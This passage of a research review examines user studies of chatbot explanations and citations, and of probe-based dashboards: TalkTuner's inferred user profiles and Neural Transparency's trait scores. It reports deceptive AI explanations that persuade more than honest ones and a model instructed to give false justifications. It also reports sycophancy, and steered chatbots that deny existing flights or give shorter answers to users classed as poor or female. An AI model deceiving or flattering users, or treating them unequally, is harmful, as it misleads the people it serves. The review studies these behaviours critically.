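| Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | 78.2 | 82.8 | 68.2 | 76.9 |
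| Correct final answers, of 200 | 89.0 | 95.4 | 105.2 | 103.0 |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 53.8% | 51.4% | 48.2% | 49.0% |
| Average confidence, 1 to 7 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

With an explanation, people gain 11.0 correct answers by accepting more of Theta's correct answers and lose 4.6 by accepting more of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy therefore rises from 44.5% to 47.7%, and confidence rises too. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls because people accept more answers in total. A company that measured only accuracy, confidence and this share would conclude that the explanations worked, although its users were accepting more wrong answers.

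Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the chatbot is right. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, users' overall accuracy would be higher with explanations than with bare answers once the chatbot was right more than about 30% of the time, and higher than with sources alone once it was right more than about 75% of the time. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would be 62.7% with bare answers, 69.2% with sources and 72.1% with explanations. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%. Overall accuracy is therefore a worse measure of whether explanations help users catch mistakes when the chatbot makes fewer of them.

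Some explanations accidentally helped people catch mistakes. Three of the twelve that defended a wrong answer contradicted themselves. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then said the country had about 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, or roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways, but several participants wrote that they had noticed the problem with the Brazilian figures.

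The benefit of sources also has limits. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but didn't click, though people who click may be more careful in general. Theta's links were also real and mostly accurate. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them picked at random. Citations raised trust even when they were random, and trust was lower among people who checked them. So a citation can make readers trust an answer more even if it is irrelevant and they never open it.

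### Length and expressed doubt

A longer explanation gives the reader more to check, but it also looks more thorough, whatever it contains. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) separated these effects in experiments with 301 people. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

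The researchers scored the estimates in two ways. The expected calibration error, or ECE, checks whether confidence matches accuracy. It sorts the estimates into bins by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of estimates in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number, and conf and acc are the bin's average confidence and actual share of right answers. Suppose someone gives half the answers a 90% chance and only 60% of those are right, and gives the other half a 50% chance and is correct about that. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The other score, called AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

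In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The participants' AUC was about 0.59 for each model, only a little better than guessing. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers, which the participants couldn't see, had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities were therefore a fairly good guide to likely errors, but readers did not get most of that information from the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration errors came mainly from overconfidence in the model.

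In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. They had the models begin each one by saying they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of the answer, and produce a long version, a short version and one with no reasons. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, but the longer text did not improve their judgement. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses that gave only the answer and the level of certainty, and the difference was not statistically significant.

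Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, with "not sure" on low-probability answers and "sure" on high ones. In these cases people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Users benefit from doubting a chatbot only if they have a better answer, and these participants rarely did. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

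### A high rating for reliability

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analyses records of how visitors move through a website. When the chatbot makes a claim such as "67.3% of South African mobile users added items to their cart", the user can hover over the number to see the steps that produced it: select mobile sessions, select South Africa, count how many reached the cart. The researchers call these links citations, although they lead to a record of the calculation rather than a web page. This kind of faithfulness is relatively easy to provide because ordinary software did the calculation and could log it, but the log does not explain why the language model chose that analysis.

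In one experiment, ninety people whose jobs involved data analysis each rated ten correct statements drawn from an online shop's data, on a scale from −3 to +3. A third saw only the statements, a third also saw the program code and its output, and a third also saw citations. A second experiment repeated this with ninety new people, but four of the ten statements were wrong and the citations marked each error in red. One wrong statement was that the shop had over 2,000 times as many sessions from the United States as from Colombia, when the data gave 1,844 times as many.

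| Average rating | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All statements correct** | | | |
| Reliability of the chatbot | 1.10 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| Own understanding of its steps | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.40 |
| **Four of ten statements wrong** | | | |
| Reliability of the chatbot | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Own understanding of its steps | 0.97 | 1.90 | 1.77 |
| Accuracy of the correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
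| Accuracy of the wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

The first experiment can't show whether citations improved anyone's judgement, because a person who believed everything would have been right every time. In the second, people with citations rated true statements almost five points higher than false ones on a six-point range, while people with no explanation rated the false statements slightly higher than the true ones. Yet the citation group rated the chatbot least reliable, significantly below the code group's rating but not significantly below that of the group without explanations. Since the chatbot was wrong four times in ten, a low rating was fair. Anyone choosing a design by perceived reliability would have picked the code, which left readers unsure about the false statements.

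The people who saw code also rated their own understanding highest, though only slightly above the citation group. One person in the code group decided that the insights "appear accurate" because they mostly matched the outputs. People can evidently feel that an explanation is clear and still miss the errors in it.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the cited steps, because people could have relied on the red marking alone. The marking also flagged every error and no correct statements. An automatic checker that missed errors might well make users less watchful, but the experiment did not test this.

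A smaller study found a large benefit from explanations alone. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Trust*, gave 20 volunteers 12 puzzles about a network in which members rate how far they trust each other. The volunteers had to predict one member's rating of another from the ratings around them. They answered every puzzle twice, with and without an explanation written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers removed the model's final answer so that the volunteers would have to read the reasoning. With explanations, accuracy rose by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%.

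Hiding the answer was sensible, but reasoning often makes its conclusion obvious, so some volunteers may have followed the model anyway. Seeing each puzzle twice could also have helped them. More importantly, the researchers averaged over all the explanations. The models got only about 67% of such ratings right in the paper's main test, and the study does not report how people did when an explanation pointed to the wrong answer. The result is good evidence that explanations can help newcomers with an unfamiliar kind of problem, but the study did not measure whether people followed the model when it was right and not when it was wrong.

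### False explanations that look like true ones

If people respond to the quality of an explanation, a false one should persuade them less than a true one of similar length and style. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,192 people. GPT-3 wrote an honest and a deceptive explanation for each of a set of news headlines and trivia statements. The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. Participants rated how likely a statement was to be true, saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Half saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while the others also saw a reason.

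The deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones. They also increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than a wrong verdict without a reason did. Part of the gap between honest and deceptive explanations may arise because an honest explanation can't do much to change the mind of someone who already holds the right belief. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably protected. But people found a deceptive explanation less credible when its premises did not support its verdict.

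The trivia half of the study needs some caution. The paper's example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classes an explanation that says the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are in fact bright orange. Such mistakes don't affect the headline half, but they make it harder to be sure what the trivia results measured.

Danry and colleagues varied whether an explanation led to the truth, not whether it matched the model's computation. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to varying faithfulness. It asked 99 people to imagine being a reporter who uses AI assistants to choose a headline. Some suggestions came with an ordinary justification, and others with one in which the model was instructed to give a false reason. When people rated each response separately, their trust did not differ significantly between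 types ($p = 0.60$) and averaged close to 4 out of 5. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed those with false justifications lower. Chatbot users normally see one justification at a time, as in the separate ratings, where the study found no significant difference in trust.

However, nobody verified that the ordinary justifications were faithful. The study compared a model told to explain itself with one told to lie.

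### Giving both sides

A justification normally argues for one answer. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), some researchers use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong answers look right. Arguments can sway people even on common-sense questions, which they hardly need a chatbot to answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), which collected 3,000 human ratings of 200 answers to such questions, model-written arguments for or against an answer changed how plausible people found it.

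One possible remedy is to show users the case against an answer as well as the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who would be able to follow an explanation but mostly unable to solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants.

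With the answer alone, people accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. An explanation that argued only for the answer raised these figures to 74.0% and 58.0%, the same pattern as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. With an explanation that argued both for and against, people accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones, the lowest share of wrong answers in any condition. The group that read R1's full chain of thought accepted 75.0% and 54.0%. With a summary of that reasoning, which is what many commercial chatbots show, the figures were 66.0% and 51.0%.

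Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation really improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the percentages of right and wrong answers accepted was 20.8 points with the two-sided explanation and 21.0 with the full chain of thought, and overall accuracy was 60.4% in both cases. The two groups were equally good at telling answers apart, but the group that read both sides was more reluctant to accept any answer. That reluctance helps when errors do serious harm, but it is a drawback when the chatbot is nearly always right. Each condition also produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements.

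After each problem, people who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Those who read R1's chain of thought said it had helped in 56.5% of cases. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. A confusing chain of thought may have been a useful sign that the problem was hard for R1.

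Many users seem to read a justification as an account of how the chatbot got its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them took its explanations this way, at least in part. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea. They had good reason to, since several studies, including *Walk the Talk?* (2025), have found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful.

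In Palod and colleagues' study, people found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer more often (83.0%) than any other explanation. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote that argument after R1 had produced the answer.

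## TalkTuner: showing users what the chatbot infers about them

In 2023, Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard and Google, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what she should wear to a fancy work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began to address her as a woman. ChatGPT could have justified the suit with valid points about formal dress without mentioning that it had inferred she was a man.

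Weaver (2025), in *Inside the Black Box*, describes this exchange as the origin of TalkTuner, a prototype that Viégas, her collaborator Martin Wattenberg and their colleagues presented in 2024. Beside the chat window, a panel shows the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as inferred by probes from the chatbot's activations. The user can change each one and ask for a new answer. TalkTuner was the first full system to show probe readings to chatbot users.

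### Building the probes

The team used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, because they could read its activations. Real conversations labelled with the user's characteristics are scarce, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat play users of each kind. The age categories were child, adolescent, adult and older adult. Education and socioeconomic status had three categories each, and gender had two. The team first included a non-binary category but dropped it because the generated conversations confused being non-binary with sexual orientation.

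To infer a user's age, the program adds a hidden, unfinished sentence like "I think the age of this user is" to the end of the conversation. Because the model would have to complete that sentence next, its activation at the last word should contain the information relevant to the user's age. A linear probe for each age category then gives the probability that the user belongs to it. The program repeats this after every turn.

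On synthetic conversations held back from training, these *reading probes* were right between 94% and 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

### Why the best reader was not the best lever

To change the profile, TalkTuner steers the model with a probe's weights, at an adjustable strength. The team got better results with a second set of probes, called *control probes*, than with the reading probes. They trained the control probes on activations from the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence.

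The control probes were two or three percentage points less accurate than the reading probes at identifying user attributes, but they did better at steering the chatbot's answers. When the team tried both sets on 30 questions per attribute, steering succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions (28 to 30) with the control probes and on 80% to 93% (24 to 28) with the reading probes. The difference is only a few questions per attribute.

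One likely reason is the position in the text. At the end of the user's message, the model is about to write its reply, which is what steering is meant to influence, whereas at the end of the added sentence it is about to name an age.

There is also a more general reason why a direction that works well for reading an attribute can work poorly for changing it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first equal to an age signal plus the length of the message, and the second equal to the length alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the age signal exactly, so the best reading direction is (1, −1). But raising the age signal while the message stays the same length moves the activation along (1, 0). Moving it along (1, −1) also lowers the second number, which changes anything the model computes from message length.

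The control probes had a larger effect when the researchers applied them more strongly. The project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, shows LLaMa2Chat recommending increasingly expensive New York apartments and cars as the researchers strengthened the "upper class" direction and left the chat history unchanged.

### Flights to Hawaii and a trip to the Maldives

Recommending more expensive apartments to richer users might count as reasonable tailoring, but the Hawaii example is harder to excuse. A user asks about transport to Hawaii, and the chatbot recommends both direct and connecting flights. When the user sets socioeconomic status to low and regenerates the answer, the chatbot says there are no direct flights.

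Whether a direct flight exists doesn't depend on the passenger's income, so changing the profile altered a statement of fact. Someone who received only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect an error. Users can notice it by comparing the two answers, which the dashboard's control makes easy.

In the Maldives example, the user asked for a ten-day itinerary. With socioeconomic status set to low, the chatbot planned eight days. This time the user could have caught the problem by counting the days, but would probably have blamed carelessness. Changing the profile and asking again suggests that the profile affected the length of the plan.

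Both examples show what the chatbot says when it is steered to treat the user as poor. They don't establish that it shortened or filtered its answers in the original conversation, where the probe's reading may have been quite different. A single comparison can also mislead, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers to the same question may differ even when the setting is the same. A careful user would regenerate the answer several times with each setting.

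### What 19 people made of the dashboard

The team tested TalkTuner on 19 people, whom Weaver describes as students. The participants used three versions: an ordinary chat window, one that also displayed the profile, and one that displayed the profile and let them change it.

After six turns of conversation, the displayed profile, which came from probes trained on invented users, was right 78% of the time on age, gender and education. However, the people in this sample were easy to guess. If everyone was an adult with a college education and about half were men, a panel that always displayed "adult", "college" and "male" would be right about 83% of the time, because it would get two attributes right for everyone and the third right for half of them. The 78% figure also leaves out socioeconomic status, the attribute behind the two travel examples.

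Over all turns, the profile was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. With so few participants, the gap might be partly luck, but it fits a pattern in newer models. *What gives you away*, a forum post that repeats this kind of probing on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, reports a strong male default. The probe gave a neutral question a 94% probability of coming from a man, and adding "as a mum of three" lowered this only to about 50%. If TalkTuner's probes had the same default, they would have been right about most men from the first message and wrong about many women until some clue appeared.

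Most reactions were favourable. Eleven participants enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it in future, and seven said without prompting that it made the chatbot more transparent. Eight were surprised that the chatbot had a profile of them at all, or that the profile was so accurate.

Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when its profile of them was accurate. The dashboard also helped some of them notice that the chatbot gave shorter and less detailed answers to users it classed as women, and discoveries like this often lowered their trust. That was a sensible response to how the chatbot actually behaved, though the study didn't measure whether the dashboard helped participants rely on the chatbot when it was right and not when it was wrong.

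Some participants felt watched. One said there was "an uncomfortable element" in the thought of an AI analysing them behind the screen, while another preferred a profile they could see and adjust to a hidden one. The controls caused a different discomfort, since a poor user has to mark themselves as poor to correct the profile. A design that has users state their preferences instead could avoid this. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), which also uses activation steering, tested sliders for preferences such as cost and ambiance, and an interface that infers the preference.

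The privacy worry is mostly about who else can see the profile. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, whom Weaver quotes, imagines a car dealer's chatbot that has inferred, by the end of a friendly conversation, how much the buyer is ready to spend.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to judge 215 inferences about themselves. A separate program had drawn these from their exported chats, so the inferences show what a model could conclude, not what ChatGPT had computed. Participants were more often curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it misrepresented them or because it was true and they didn't think the system should have it. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using such inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside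 apps doing so.

### Wrong about the person, right about the treatment

In the TalkTuner study, the panel showed one man a profile that was wrong about him, but the chatbot's answers suited the person in the profile. The panel had therefore accurately shown how the chatbot was treating him.

In Viégas's case, too, a panel showing "male" would have been wrong about her but would have explained the advice about the suit. It would also have been more useful to her than a correct panel, because users need to find and fix wrong assumptions that shape the answer.

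This makes the 78% hard to interpret. It measures agreement with the participants' real characteristics, whereas the dashboard is supposed to display the chatbot's assumptions. When a probe is wrong about the user, either the chatbot is wrong too and the display is working, or the probe has misread the chatbot. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth. In the man's case, the answers he received fitted the false profile, which showed that the chatbot itself was wrong about him. To distinguish the two kinds of error across a whole study, researchers would have to score how the chatbot treated each participant as well as who the participant was.

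### How much of the profile was in the wording

The synthetic training data raises another problem. A chatbot playing a child or a pensioner tends to exaggerate the part, so a probe may be able to recognise it while relying very little on the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training a classifier on TalkTuner's conversations without a language model, using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

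| Accuracy on synthetic conversations | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone | Most common category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 33% |

The simple classifier did about as well as the reading probes and slightly better than every control probe. Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining room it fills:

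$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the score obtained from the wording alone, and the ceiling is the best possible score. For gender, the rounded figures give $U$ = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, so the reading probe achieves about a quarter of the possible improvement over the floor. With floors this high, a one-point difference changes $U$ a lot, and Garg prefers to compare the raw scores.

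When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. This suggests that some of the clues it used came from how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays a user, rather than from the user's traits.

Garg notes that high accuracy on these conversations can't establish that LLaMa2Chat has an internal model of its user, but that the result doesn't show it lacks one either. The best evidence for an internal model is the steering, which made the chatbot deny that direct flights exist. A word counter can guess that a user is poor, but it can't be used to change the chatbot's answers in this way.

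In *What Kind of User Are You?*, the TalkTuner team (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later studied several open chatbots using causal mediation analysis. They measured how the user's characteristics changed the internal representation, and then how changing the representation changed the answer. Over 120 requests, steering had the same effects as stating the user's characteristics in the prompt. This makes it less likely that steering worked only through a route the chatbots don't normally use.

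Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on Reddit comments by real people. Although the probes were trained only on synthetic conversations, they correctly predicted the writers' self-reported gender 89.5% of the time. So the probes had learned more than patterns specific to chatbot role-play. But Reddit comments aren't conversations with an assistant, and the test covered only gender.

### Tracing one answer back to an emoji

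TalkTuner displays a profile of the user but doesn't show which words produced it. *What gives you away* addresses this with 520 pairs of messages that differ in a single feature, such as slang, spelling or grammar. Adding one emoji changed the gender the probe inferred in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar tended to raise the inferred education level. Switching between British and American spelling had almost no effect.

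In one example, a user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the probe classified the user as male. Adding an emoji to the end of the message changed the classification to female, and the reply put more emphasis on anxiety and reassurance. The experimenter then kept the emoji but steered the model's activations back towards "male", and the emphasis on anxiety disappeared. This is only one example, on a small model.

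A reader of the post objected that the male default might come from the probe rather than the model. To check, the author asked the model directly for the user's gender after one neutral message. The model answered "male" 78% of the time, while the probe leaned male 85% of the time in the same round of checks. Most of the bias therefore seems to come from the model, but a dashboard built on this probe might exaggerate it.

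### One vector for reading and steering

According to Weaver, participants at a 2025 workshop where Viégas and Wattenberg showed TalkTuner complained that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. They wanted future work to use real conversations. Holmov and colleagues use about 27,000 real chats, along with 31,000 adversarial prompts. They also try to close the gap between reading a model's internal state and steering it by training a single representation for both.

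Their method runs two frozen copies of a model. The first processes a conversation, and a learned matrix $A$ compresses its activation $h$ into a list of 128 numbers, $v = Ah$. The second copy receives a multiple-choice question about the user but not the conversation. A second learned matrix, $B$, writes the short list into its activation $h'$:

$$\tilde{h}' = h' + Bv$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the second copy's answer probabilities match those the model gives when given the conversation. Since $v$ is the second copy's only source of information about this user, it must contain all the user information needed to match those probabilities.

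On Llama-3.1-8B, steering through $v$ changed the model's answer about the user to the chosen one 78% of the time, compared with 21% for a direction taken from the ordinary activations and 13% for a random one. The advantage was smaller on the two other models. Steering one attribute also changed the answers about the other twelve 37% of the time on average, so a user who corrected their income on a dashboard might unknowingly change their inferred education as well.

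Holmov and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on artificial prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. On a measure that gives each category equal weight, the probes scored between 0.98 and 0.99 on similar prompts but between 0.39 and 0.43 on natural conversations. TalkTuner's role-played chats were less explicit than these cues, so its probes' scores might drop less, but their 98% on synthetic users may not carry over to real ones.

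In the natural conversations, the "right" answer was whatever the model said about the user when asked. That suits a dashboard meant to display the chatbot's assumptions, as long as the chatbot can report them, which it may not be able to do. Another forum post, *do llms change their minds about their users and know it*, trained probes on TalkTuner's age conversations and found that they detected age well from Llama-3.2-3B's activations. When asked to name the user's age group, however, the model mostly answered "child", whoever the user was. Steering the activations towards the correct group made its answers more accurate.

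## Neural Transparency: showing users the chatbot's behavioural traits

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab have built a panel that describes the chatbot, rather than the user as TalkTuner's does. It shows readings for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In their first study, participants designed a chatbot and saw its readings before talking to it. In the second, the readings changed during the conversation.

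A chatbot's traits depend heavily on its system prompt, the instructions it is given before a conversation starts about how to behave. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, point out that people on platforms such as Character.AI have made millions of chatbots by writing such prompts, often with little idea of how the chatbots will behave. For example, a prompt that asks for a supportive friend may produce a chatbot that never disagrees.

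### From opposite instructions to a score

To find a direction for empathy, the researchers had Claude write five pairs of opposite system prompts. In one pair, the first prompt called for deep understanding and compassion, and the second for detachment, "focusing only on facts" and dismissing the person's feelings as irrelevant. Claude also wrote 40 questions, such as how to support a close friend who has just lost their job. The model answered every question under every prompt, producing 400 replies. GPT-4.1-mini then rated how much of the trait each reply showed, and the researchers discarded replies that had not followed their instructions.

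They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each reply, then over all the empathetic replies and all the unempathetic ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

This method is called difference of means. Runjin Chen and colleagues used it in 2025 to find directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and named these directions *persona vectors*. The method needs no training and less data than a linear probe. Features that the two sets of replies share, such as the topics of the questions, largely cancel out. But any consistent difference between the sets stays in $v$, even if it is unrelated to empathy.

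The score of a new activation $a$ is

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the averages are (1, 2) for empathetic replies and (−3, −1) for unempathetic ones. Then $v$ = (4, 3) and $\lVert v \rVert^2$ = 25. The empathetic average scores (4 + 6)/25 = 0.4 and the unempathetic one scores (−12 − 3)/25 = −0.6. These two scores always differ by exactly 1, because their difference is $v \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert^2$. A new activation of (2, −1) scores (8 − 3)/25 = 0.2, a little less than the empathetic average.

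The zero point is harder to interpret. A score of zero means that the activation is perpendicular to $v$, not necessarily that it is halfway between the averages. In this example, the halfway point has a score of −0.1. An activation of (0.5, −1) scores −0.04, so it is slightly closer to the empathetic average, but the display would label it "unempathetic" because the label depends on the score's sign. Before displaying the scores, the researchers rescale the positive and negative ones separately, so that the most extreme scores from a set of test prompts become 1 and −1 while zero stays the same.

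### Designing a companion

In the first study, 80 people each wrote a system prompt for an emotional support companion running on Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Before chatting, they predicted how strongly the companion would show eight traits, each with two opposite poles, such as honest and sycophantic. Then 42 of them saw a circular "sunburst" chart with a wedge for each pole, where longer wedges meant higher scores. The others saw only definitions of the traits. Both groups had ten minutes to chat and could revise their prompts.

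The predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 poles. The researchers left out the sixteenth, "toxic", because none of the companions scored above zero on it. People expected their companions to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated.

Yet the predictions rose and fell with the scores on all 15 poles, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. People had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more empathy, and their errors were mostly about how much. But the size of those errors depends on what the top of each scale means. A participant might give the top rating to the kindest chatbot they could imagine, whereas a score of 1 stood for the most extreme prompts Claude had written. The researchers also acknowledge that having only five rating steps towards each pole may have made the predictions look too extreme.

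Some of the scores also tracked their traits poorly. To check them, the researchers had Claude write system prompts for five levels of each trait, then fitted a straight line relating level to score. The share of the variation in the scores that the line accounted for ($R^2$) was between 0.73 and 0.90 for five traits, but only about 0.56 for encouragement and sycophancy and 0.34 for hallucination. People greatly overestimated how encouraging, honest and factual their companions would be, and all three overestimates involve these poorly measured traits.

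Everyone made their predictions before the display appeared, so the 11 misjudged poles do not show whether it helps. Participants made no new predictions afterwards, and the display made no significant difference to how confident they were that they could predict unintended behaviour. It also had little effect on what they did. Those with the display wrote 1.64 versions of their prompt on average, compared with 1.58 for those without it, and the two groups' final chatbots had similar scores.

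The display group did report more trust in their companions, averaging 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 ($p = 0.042$). This was the only significant difference among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers. The *change* in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups, so part of the gap may have been there from the start.

If the display raised trust, it is not clear that it should have. According to the scores, most people had built a companion that was less honest than they expected, and learning this should have made them more cautious. One participant did use the display as a warning. They had asked for truth and honesty, saw little of either on the chart, and then caught the chatbot presenting false information.

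People liked the chart anyway, rating its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the work, Pataranutaporn concludes that "transparency alone is not enough" and describes a follow-up on how the model's internal activity changes during a conversation.

### Following the traits through a conversation

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) is a follow-up study that used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. The first directions for toxicity and sycophancy worked poorly, partly because Llama often refused to produce such replies. The researchers then generated five times as many replies for these two traits and used a stronger model to rate the replies.

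For a more thorough test of the scores, Neural Transparency used 100 system prompts per trait, written by Claude, with ten at each level from 1 to 10. $R^2$ was at least 0.90 for all six traits. Three people, one of them an author, rated a sample of 60 prompts, and their ratings differed from the intended level by about one point on average.

This is good evidence that the scores follow the strength of an instruction in the system prompt. But nobody compared the scores with how empathetic or toxic the resulting replies were. $R^2$ also doesn't measure whether the scale is right, since a straight line fits just as well if every score is doubled or shifted down by 0.4.

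The study had 246 participants and two sessions. In each session, people read a system prompt, rated the chatbot on the six traits from −10 to +10, chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again. One session used an ordinary assistant and the other a bold character willing to role-play. Nobody had a display in the first session. For the second, the researchers assigned people at random to three conditions:

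- 81 people had no display.
- 85 people saw a static sunburst, computed from the system prompt alone.
- 80 people saw a live sunburst that changed after each message, along with a chart of how one trait had moved. A notice such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" marked the trait that had changed most.

The main outcome was *calibration error*, the gap between a person's ratings and the scores:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(r_t - b_t)^2}$$

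Here $r_t$ is the rating for trait $t$, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and $b_t$ is the chatbot's score. Ratings given after the chat were compared mainly with the chatbot's average score over the conversation. Someone who is off by 0.5 on every trait has an error of 0.5. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones with the same total.

In the second session, people with either display made smaller errors than people with none, by an average of a little over a third of a standard deviation ($d = -0.36$). If the errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a display would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. People with the live display also did better than people with the static one ($d = -0.32$, $p = 0.037$). The displays helped mostly with the role-play chatbot, whose scores were harder to guess.

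A static display can go out of date. One participant, P234, used the display to guide their ratings and concluded that the chatbot had matched its prompt very well. They rated the chatbot mildly sycophantic (+0.5), although its sycophancy score had been −0.74 or lower (towards "honest") on 10 of 13 turns.

Only the group without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale. Their trust also rose, by 0.27 points. Karny and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the displays reduce overconfidence. They may be right, but finding a significant rise in only one group does not establish that the groups differed. That would require comparing the changes directly. The trust result is also the opposite of the first study's, where people who saw the display trusted their chatbots more.

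### Judging users by the numbers on the display

The second study's measure of accuracy has a serious problem. It judged people's ratings against the same internal scores that the display showed. People with a display could look at the scores, while those without one had to guess them from the conversation. The problem is clearest in the ratings made before the chat, because the sunburst was next to the rating form. The comparison of these ratings produced the largest effect ($d = -0.49$), and the researchers themselves treat it mainly as a check that people understood the chart.

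They reply that users could not simply copy the answer for the ratings after the chat. The instructions told users to judge the whole interaction, which required combining readings from many turns.

The reply is somewhat convincing. The average score never appeared on the screen, and people who copied the last sunburst would have come closest to the *final* score. Measured against the final score, however, the live display had no significant advantage over the static one, so the people who had it probably did more than copy the last thing they saw.

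But combining the readings doesn't make them correct. Suppose the empathy scores over three turns are −0.2, −0.6 and −0.4. A user who averages them and rates the chatbot −0.4 has an error of zero on that trait, even without reading its replies. The error would still be zero if the scores came from a faulty or random direction. The study therefore shows that ordinary people can read the display and summarise it over a conversation. Whether they also understood the chatbot better depends on whether the scores were right.

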